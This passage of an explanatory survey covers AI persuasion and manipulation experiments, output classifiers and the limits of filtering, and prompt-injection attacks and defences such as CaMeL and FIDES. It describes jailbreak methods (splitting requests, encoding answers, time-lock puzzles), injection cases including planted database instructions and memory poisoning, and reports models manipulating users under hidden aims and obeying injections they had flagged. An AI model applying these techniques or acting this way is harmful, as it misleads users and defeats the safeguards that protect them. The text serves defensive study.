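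In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) applied the method to real elections. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Preferences shifted more than they typically do in response to video advertisements. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Vargiu and Nai add that a model told to stay truthful can still spread uneven inaccuracies, because it has more information about some things than about others.

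*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and ordinary online workers by 8.2. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

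The advantage came largely from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost at once, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages to match, its lead over debaters given extra coaching fell to zero, and the average number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. This suggests a defence that doesn't require anyone to judge a model's content, since limiting how much the model can say makes it less persuasive.

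Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Relying on readers to notice falsehoods during a fluent conversation therefore looks like a weak defence, at least on topics they haven't studied.

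### How long the effects last, and how much is at stake

The persuasion fades, though not completely. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect in the *Nature* experiments remained after more than a month. The longest follow-up is from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and AI systems five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, though repeated use is the more realistic case for someone who uses a chatbot every day.

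Changing people's opinions also does not necessarily change their behaviour. In one test from the 2026 experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Relative to the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6%. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

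*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (November 2026) reports another experiment, which found no effect on donations even at the time. The researchers recruited 600 people, 150 of them to act as advisers, and kept 572 after exclusions. The others entered a lottery for £97 and had to decide beforehand how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. The two experiments' findings don't necessarily conflict. Claude had instructions to raise money and a strategy for doing so, whereas ChatGPT was there to give advice, its users knew they were talking to an AI, and the sum at stake was nearly a hundred times larger.

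All these participants were volunteers in paid studies, and most conversations were long compared with political ads. A campaign would have to get people to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with its chatbot. Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia cautions that it isn't clear whether the results would carry over to real politics. The experiments are good evidence that a model can shift opinions in a single conversation, but they provide little evidence about elections, large financial decisions or beliefs that people have held for years.

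### Advisers with a hidden aim

Manipulation experiments come closer to measuring harm, because the researcher knows which choice would be worse for the participant. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes one by Sabour and colleagues, who gave advisers built on GPT-4o a hidden objective. The odds that a participant would choose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. If, for example, 20% of people would have chosen the worse option anyway (odds of 1 to 4), a fivefold increase in the odds would raise that share to 56%, and an eightfold increase would raise it to 67%. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* adds that the advisers did this without instructions on which tactics to use.

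A model can also learn such habits without anyone giving it a hidden aim. Williams and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to win users' approval learned to target the users most open to manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* also summarises their work.

Developers cannot reliably measure this danger by counting manipulative phrases in a model's output. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut et al., 2026) distinguishes propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, which is how far it changes what people believe and do. Its experiments involved 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, covered public policy, finance and health, and attached real stakes to some decisions. In these experiments, propensity did not reliably predict efficacy. A filter that removed every recognisably manipulative sentence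 might therefore leave much of the effect on readers in place.

Warnings to the reader have had mixed results. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. This is an awkward kind of protection, since the model was arguing for the consensus among economists. Simply labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

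### How an output classifier works

When an output offers a dangerous capability, warning the reader won't help, because the reader wants the content. The usual defence is an output classifier, and Anthropic's are among the best documented.

The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), starts with a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A constitution for chemical weapons, for example, has to forbid instructions for making a nerve agent but allow ordinary chemistry homework. A language model then generates many example conversations of both kinds, and the developers train the classifiers on these, along with large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, they can change the constitution and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

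The system had an input classifier that checked the user's prompt and an output classifier that checked the answer while the model was producing it. A streaming classifier can stop an answer halfway, but it can't withdraw sentences the user has already read. Timing mattered for the same reason in SearchLeak, where Copilot's safeguard took effect after the browser had acted.

In Anthropic's automated test of this version, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% against the same model without classifiers. But the system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed about 23% more computing power.

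*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Further testing had shown that attackers could get past the first version in two ways. They could scatter a forbidden request across harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in a code that looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. The new version uses an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The prompt might, for example, define "food flavouring" as something else, so that a harmful answer looks harmless on its own.

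Reading everything with a larger model was 50% more expensive than before, so the team made the system work in stages. The first stage is a *linear probe*. While a language model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, from which it computes the next word. The probe takes these existing numbers ψ, multiplies each by a learned weight, and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

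p(harm) = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe takes very little compute. On one open model, it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

A probe that reacts to every suspicious word would block many harmless answers. The team therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time during training, so that it would respond to sustained evidence of harm. They also gave more weight to the parts of an answer where the probe's harm scores were highest. Otherwise, harmful answers with harmless introductions would have trained the probe to flag harmless introductions.

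In the production version, the probe screens every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score combines the outputs of both, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The combination works better than two ordinary classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
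| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The first row is the team's later implementation of the older design, which is why its refusal rate is lower than the 0.38% from 2025. A "serious vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

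These vulnerability rates are based on very small counts. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production version and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement on the previous generation, which had 13 in 695,000, is more convincing. In some 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets the system to answer all eight questions at that level of detail, for the production version. Nobody found one for the two-stage system during the paid testing programme either, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

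The same technique should work for other content that can be recognised as harmful from the conversation alone, and developers also use classifiers to detect prompt injection. Classifiers are much less suited to detecting falsehoods. A wrong registration deadline for Michigan looks like a right one, so a classifier would have to look up the date, as a fact-checker would. OWASP's advice on misinformation therefore includes retrieving information from trusted databases and having people check important answers. The dishonest insurance adviser is even harder to detect. Every sentence may be true, and the advice is harmful because of the adviser's hidden aim and the customer's circumstances, neither of which has to appear in the text.

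### What the error rates mean in practice

When harmful outputs are rare, most of the outputs that a classifier blocks can be harmless, even if its error rates are low. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. If it checks 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, it blocks 950 of the harmful ones and misses 50. It also blocks 3,996 harmless outputs, so only about 19% of the outputs it blocks are harmful.

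In general, if a share p of outputs is harmful, the classifier detects a share d of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the rest, then

share of blocked outputs that are harmful = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is very small, f matters more than d. Raising detection from 95% to 99% in this example would catch 40 more harmful outputs but would not reduce the 3,996 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would reduce them to about 500, and roughly two-thirds of blocked outputs would then be harmful. This is why developers put so much effort into lowering the false alarm rate by fractions of a percent. The rarity of false alarms doesn't help a user whose legitimate question about toxicology is blocked, and a service with a billion conversations would still produce hundreds of thousands of them.

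The 50 misses are also misleading as an average, because attackers' requests aren't typical of all traffic. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a person who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider can ban an account after the first few. Anthropic's testers count universal jailbreaks and the hours needed to find them because, once someone has a method that works every time, the average block rate is a poor guide to what they can get.

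### Why no filter can be perfect

Some researchers have tried to prove that filtering by meaning must fail. Their theorems are sound but depend on assumptions that matter a lot in practice.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, which rules out a general algorithm for deciding what arbitrary programs do. A language model can output a program, or instructions that amount to one. If "harmful" means that the program does something harmful when it runs, then no filter can classify every possible output correctly. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that is allowed to make mistakes, such as one that refuses whatever it cannot analyze, including some harmless programs. It also doesn't obviously apply to a plain paragraph about nerve agents.

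A second argument in the paper is closer to real attacks. A user asks the model to apply a reversible transformation g to its answer, such as a cipher. The filter receives g(x) instead of the forbidden text x, and the user reverses the transformation afterwards. Without access to g, the filter must treat almost any string as one that could encode a forbidden answer. The argument assumes that the model can apply g reliably and that the filter can't infer it. An exchange classifier weakens the second assumption because its input includes the prompt in which the user explained the transformation.

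Cunningham and colleagues also tested the first assumption by having Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. So a disguise can make the attacker's answer considerably worse, although the gap between the two figures suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) show in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that a filter and a person can read the same text differently, so the mismatch can also arise without a cipher.

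Glukhov and colleagues' third argument, which doesn't rely on the theory of computation, is that a person can assemble a forbidden output from permitted ones. Code that encrypts files is useful in a backup program, code that sends a key to a server is routine, and a firmly worded demand for payment is an ordinary writing request. Together they make up most of a ransomware attack. A perfect classifier that judged each answer separately would correctly allow all three. The attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to join them, which excludes many people, but a filter can detect the pattern only if it compares requests across conversations and perhaps across accounts.

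Persuasive outputs can pose a similar problem. AIhub reported Rand's remark that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A fact-checker that checks each claim separately will pass them all and miss the omission.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask a different question. Even where a filter could in principle decide correctly, can it do so in a reasonable time? They assume that the filter has less computing time than the model it protects, as a practical filter must if it isn't to double the cost. Their proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which anyone can make quickly but which take a fixed number of steps to solve, however many computers work in parallel. The classic puzzle asks for

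2^(2^t) mod N

where N is the product of two large secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square a number t times in succession, while the person who made the puzzle can use the primes as a shortcut. An attacker can lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle and choose t so that the model has time to open it and the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues show that there are models for which prompts of this kind are indistinguishable from harmless ones to any efficient filter.

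Ball and colleagues prove a related result for outputs, also under cryptographic assumptions. The intuition is that a reader can spend hours decoding an answer, while the filter has to decide before the answer appears. The theorems show that such models can exist, but not that a deployed chatbot would solve a long cryptographic puzzle internally and then follow the instructions hidden in it. A filter could also refuse prompts that contain unexplained blocks of random-looking text, although Ball and colleagues' construction hides the puzzle in text that looks ordinary.

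Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside the model will be enough and that judgment has to be part of the model itself. Anthropic's linear probe is a small step in this direction because it reads the model's own activations. If the model has decoded a hidden request, its activations should contain some trace of the result, though no theorem guarantees that the probe, which computes a weighted sum of them, will find it.

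Despite these results, a filter can be useful without being perfect. Finding a universal jailbreak for the previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers took an average of 27 hours by the testers' estimates, and the only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Many people who might misuse a chatbot don't have that much time or skill, and some of those who do could find the information elsewhere. How useful an imperfect filter is depends on the type of harm. If a filter stops 95% of wrong answers about registration deadlines, it protects about 95% of the voters who would have been misled, and each miss does roughly the same harm. With weapon instructions, a single miss can matter more than all the successes, and the person who gets the instructions is likely to be the one who tried hardest.

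## Prompt injection: outputs read by another language model

A language model reads text for its meaning, as a person does, but it works inside a software system and may have access to someone's e-mail or database. Prompt injection exploits both facts. The malicious text can be ordinary language, but security specialists usually group the attack with software exploits because its immediate target is a system. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score, as it would any other software flaw, although the e-mail that started the attack read like a business request.

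The consequences resemble those of an exploit too. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) describes the most dangerous injections as *confused deputy* attacks, in which a party with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into misusing its authority. For example, a stranger who has no permission to delete your e-mails could write to your assistant, which does, and trick it into deleting them.

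### From one agent's summary to another's instructions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents in which one agent's output takes control of another. An orchestrator receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to a database agent, which can look up job applicants, and a notification agent, which can send e-mails and Slack messages. The user asks the system to summarize all the applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to e-mail the same information to an outside address.

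The database agent returns the records, including the planted sentence. The orchestrator has a model summarise them, and the summary still contains the planted request. The orchestrator then pastes the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treats everything in the orchestrator's message as instructions from its user. It carries out both requests, so Julie gets the summary and the attacker gets a copy.

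The first two agents followed the same steps they would have without the attack. Only the notification agent's plan changed, because the planted sentence reached it as part of an order rather than as an entry in a table. All three agents were using CaMeL, one of the strongest known defences, but it failed to prevent this change.

An agent can also later read its own output. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) describes a demonstration on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised it correctly and asked whether the summary had helped. The user's answer, positive or negative, triggered an instruction in the document to store a rule in Copilot's memory, and the rule influenced later conversations. Deleting the document afterwards would not have removed the rule.

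### How it differs from a jailbreak

People often use "prompt injection" for jailbreaks as well, which Willison (2024) objected to in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By Willison's definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a jailbreak tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application, and the term applies only if the application joins untrusted text to a prompt its developer trusts. Willison chose the name because SQL injection also depends on joining strings.

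In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the harm comes from what the user then reads, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually a victim. The attacker may request something that no safety training would teach a model to refuse, such as forwarding e-mails, which is a normal task for an e-mail assistant. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, so no classifier could tell which it is from the sentence alone.

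Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a source with more authority, such as the developer's instructions.

### No boundary between instructions and data

Language models receive data and commands together. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares them with American telephone switches in the 1960s, which took their commands as tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. A plastic whistle from a cereal box could produce the tone that gave free calls. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not prevent all such tricks until it moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. Nobody knows how to separate data from commands in a language model, and the essay points out that a model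 is useful largely because the data it receives changes what it does.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that developers who take the comparison seriously will expect a similar fix. A database engine executes instructions but stores data, so a parameterised query can keep the two separate. A language model processes all the text it receives in the same way, by predicting the next token. David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there may never be a complete fix. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

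*Role tags*, which label text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself, are the closest thing models have to a boundary. Developers train models to give each role a different level of authority. Ye and colleagues tested whether the tags determine who a model takes to be speaking. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a linear probe to identify the tag from the model's activations. Since only the tag varied, the probe could learn only the tag's effect. They then put text that sounded like a user in tool-output tags. In three models, the probe gave a 79% to 88% probability that it was user text, so the text's style outweighed its tag.

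This measurement also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe detected the least role confusion, and 70% of the time when it detected the most.

Style also complicates the idea that prompt injection acts purely by meaning. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues had a model rephrase the injected text, keeping its argument but removing the style of the source it imitated. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The attack relied on both a request the model could understand and wording that gave the request authority. Still, a developer can't encode style the way they can encode an angle bracket in HTML.

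### Training and detection

Most defences try to separate instructions from other text or to detect injected instructions. *StruQ* and *SecAlign* train a model to follow instructions only when they appear in a designated part of the prompt. *Spotlighting* marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the rest of the prompt. *DataSentinel* gives a model a test instruction along with the incoming text and checks whether the text stops the model from following it. *MELON* runs an agent once with the user's task and once with the task masked. If the agent takes the same action both times, it is probably following an injected instruction.

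Such methods often do well against a fixed set of attacks. Spotlighting's developers reduced attack success from over 50% to below 2%, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). But a real attacker can study a defence and try again. In October 2025, 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 injection and jailbreak defences with attacks that adapted to each one. Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) summarises the results. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attack success near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting stopped 72% of the fixed attacks in this study and 1% of the adaptive ones. Attack success against MELON rose from 0% to 89%. Human participants in a 500-person competition with $20,000 in prizes defeated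 every defence.

Newer models have become much harder to fool with known attacks, and the gap between models is now wide. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in 45 scenarios, with instructions planted in the descriptions and output of external tools. The attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

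The low figures don't prove that the problem is nearly solved. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 injected tasks without any extra defence. They caution that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since large-scale adaptive testing has broken every leading model it has been tried on. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem".

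Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same models through 12 widely used frameworks for building agents and found no intentional defence against poisoned tool descriptions in any of them. In nine of the frameworks, attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time. Developers who want protection that doesn't depend on the model would have to add it themselves. A simple scanner for suspicious descriptions rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios, along with 7.2% of harmless descriptions. They reported five problems to four vendors, who rejected all five reports.

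### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The alternative is a structural defence. For example, David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party has its privileges reduced to that party's level. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, similarly limits an unsupervised agent to at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. Willison liked the rule but pointed out that an agent with only the first and last can still do harm. Meta then changed its label for such pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

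Many useful tasks need all three, so researchers have looked for ways to divide an agent internally. In Willison's dual-model pattern, a *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the e-mail to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`. The privileged model receives only the variable names, not the e-mail or the summary. Willison allows an exception for answers that ordinary software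 can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, also identified a gap in it. Suppose the person who asked a chatbot about salt now wants an assistant to summarise that conversation and send it to a doctor, whose address is in the clinic's last e-mail. The privileged model never reads the e-mail, but the quarantined model has to read it to find the address, and an instruction in the e-mail could make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan would be unchanged, but the summary would go to the attacker.

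CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built, closes this gap by having the privileged model write its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the request to the doctor, a simplified program might be:

```
chat = read_conversation("salt")
mail = latest_email("clinic")
address = quarantined("Find the doctor's address", mail)
summary = quarantined("Summarise this", chat)
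send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks which values depend on which others. It attaches labels called *capabilities* to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. Here `address` depends on `mail`, so its label shows that it came from an e-mail. A policy might allow the message if the address is already in the user's contacts and otherwise ask the user first (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

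The design gives *control-flow integrity*, which means that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model finishes the program before anything untrusted arrives. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals.

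The guarantees are only as good as the policies, which someone has to write and maintain. If a policy refers too many decisions to users, they get into the habit of approving everything. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage such policies.

The attack on the job applicants' data worked because each agent had its own privileged model. The orchestrator handled the summary as an untrusted value, which its planner never saw. But the orchestrator pasted that value into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They show that it affects nearly any hierarchy of such agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data. If an agent with such a tool has a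 subordinate, some request will make the agent read the data and then send the subordinate a message based on it. If only the subordinate has the tool, the agent above can call the subordinate, receive the data and send back a message based on it. In both cases, untrusted text shapes a message that the next planner treats as trusted.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message one agent sends another into instructions and values. The receiving planner can read the instructions but can use the values only by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This is similar to a parameterised query. For example, the orchestrator instructs the notification agent to send "the provided content" and supplies the content separately.

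In tests with five models, prompt injections succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL running separately in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got through separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. But on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL agents lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points compared with undefended ones, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

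Planning in advance is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to such agents. Their plans needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches, and roughly half the steps were only fallbacks. Larger models kept up to 57% of their normal performance. This setting also made a remaining weakness easier to see. False information on the screen can steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan, such as the step meant for when a payment has gone through, even though it hasn't. The attacker can do this without adding anything to the plan, much as the false earthquake readings in Libicki's example added nothing to the reactor's program.

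### Labels and information flow

CaMeL's labels are a technique from *information-flow control*, an older branch of computer security that tracks how data from one source influences other data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies this approach to agents that decide on each step as they go instead of writing a full program first.

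FIDES gives every message, action and tool result a label for confidentiality and another for integrity, which is how far the system may trust it. The labels form a *lattice*, an ordering with a rule for combining any two of them. If x has label ℓ(x) and y has label ℓ(y), anything made from both has the label

ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔, called the *join*, is the least restrictive label that respects both. When a confidentiality label is a set of permitted readers, the join is the intersection of the two sets. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. For integrity, anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

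The same rule applies to the agent's *context*, all the text currently given to its model. Once an untrusted e-mail enters the context, a policy can forbid any consequential action, such as sending mail to an outside address. The agent could then do little after reading its first e-mail, so FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable whenever the result would change the context's label. If the agent needs something from the variable, a quarantined model can extract it in a restricted format.

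How much this limits the agent depends on whether its next step depends on the hidden data. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final answer would solve it, whatever the data contained. Forwarding the latest invoice to an accountant nearly fits this definition. "Complete the tasks due today in my TODO app" does not, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do, and an attacker may have added to it.

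With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. Under the same kind of strict enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, practical attacks worked on every design they tested, including FIDES, so separating models and variables does not provide security without the checks.

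*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves such guarantees mathematically. In its formal language for agents, changing data labelled as untrusted cannot change any value that tests as trusted. An attacker who rewrites an e-mail therefore cannot change a recipient that the program requires to be trusted. The attacker can still change a summary of the e-mail, since the summary is also untrusted, and the theorem does not limit the claims it may contain.

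### Correct actions and a false summary

Suppose the assistant runs the program for the doctor as planned. The quarantined model has to read the chatbot's reply about salt, and it may obey the reply's instruction to leave out the warnings. It has no tools, so it can alter only `summary`. The interpreter checks that the address is the doctor's and that the doctor may read the conversation, then sends the message. The doctor receives an account of the patient's new diet that gives no sign it might be dangerous.

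Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL does not aim to prevent attacks of this kind, such as an injection that makes an assistant misreport what an e-mail contains without leaking private data. They also exclude phishing messages that the assistant passes on to the user. CaMeL controls which actions the system takes and where data goes, so it largely removes the exploit-level threat from prompt injection. The meaning-level threat remains, because a person can still read a false summary and believe it. CaMeL's labels could help the reader a little. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that an application could use them to show where a statement came from, so that a user could see that a warning supposedly from Google had arrived in a stranger's e-mail.

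*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) measured how easily injected text can distort a language model's summaries of computer logs. Security staff rely on these summaries, and attackers can often write to the logs. In 96% of trials against simple defences, one type of injection made the summary omit the attack, understate it or conclude that nobody needed to act. The summaries almost never stated that the activity was benign, so a monitor looking for that verdict would have missed nearly all of them. Restricting the model to set templates reduced the success rate to 38%, but the model could still misread the log and choose a reassuring template.

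Chang and colleagues have a name for attacks that leave an agent's actions alone. Their taxonomy classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories:

| Dimension | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| Source | Untrusted or trusted |
| Fragmentation | One input or several |
| Visibility to the user | Visible or hidden |
| Readability once visible | Direct or after decoding |
| Condition | None or a stated trigger |
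| Agent's stored state | Unchanged or modified |
| Topic | Unrelated or related to the user's task |
| Intended effect | Changes which tools the agent uses, or content only |
| User's original task | Disrupted or preserved |

An injection is *content-only* if it leaves the agent's sequence of actions unchanged but alters what the agent passes to a tool or writes in its answer. For example, a user asks for a summary of an invoice for $500, and injected text in the invoice makes the agent report $50. The agent still writes a summary, as it was asked to, so a check on its actions would not detect the injection.

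This category is wider than CaMeL's non-goal because it also includes sending an expected payment to the wrong account. CaMeL's policies can catch that by checking where the account number came from, if someone has written a suitable policy. No such check would catch the false total in the summary. The category also includes an attack that ends as an ordinary software exploit. Text in a spreadsheet made a command-line assistant include customer data in an escape sequence, and the macOS terminal that displayed the answer sent the data out in a network request. The agent had only written an answer, and a filter in front of the terminal would have stopped the leak.

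Researchers have tested defences unevenly across these types. Taking nine two-way dimensions two at a time gives 144 combinations, and Chang and colleagues found that 19 of them appeared in none of the nine benchmarks they examined. They then rewrote 40 AgentDojo cases as content-only attacks, each related to the user's task and dependent on a condition. None of the original 40 worked on the model they tested, GPT-5.6-Luna. Of the rewritten attacks, 17.5% worked without any defence, 20% with MELON, 7.5% with PromptArmor (which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions) and 2.5% with CaMeL.

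That last result is only weak evidence that CaMeL protects content. The ranking could be due to chance, since 2.5% of 40 is one attack and 7.5% is three. CaMeL also completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks, compared with 90% for PromptArmor, and an attack can't produce a false summary if the agent fails to write one at all. The experiment is better evidence that a model can resist a familiar set of attacks and still be vulnerable to others.

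*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found a similar weakness in two other systems that check an agent's actions while it runs, Progent and the full version of DRIFT. Its attacks tampered with the user's own task instead of replacing it. The two systems blocked between 0.0% and 9.7% of the corrupted tool calls that agents made, and only checks on a call's arguments blocked any. A component of DRIFT that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it did better. It fully removed 53% to 60% of the attacks, but only about 26% to 34% for two kinds of tampering.

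An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it instructions. A false claim in a document can end up in a summary because the model treats it as true. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* points out that DataSentinel cannot detect this by design, since a claim without instructions does not stop the model from following the instruction that DataSentinel plants as a test. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism of defences that separate instructions from data. It describes attacks on AI research assistants that contain no instructions and instead use slanted rewrites or true evidence. Strictly, such attacks are misinformation read first by a model, rather than prompt injection. They don't always succeed. In one experiment, planted comments claiming that a piece of code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing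 models.

### Traits that pass through training data

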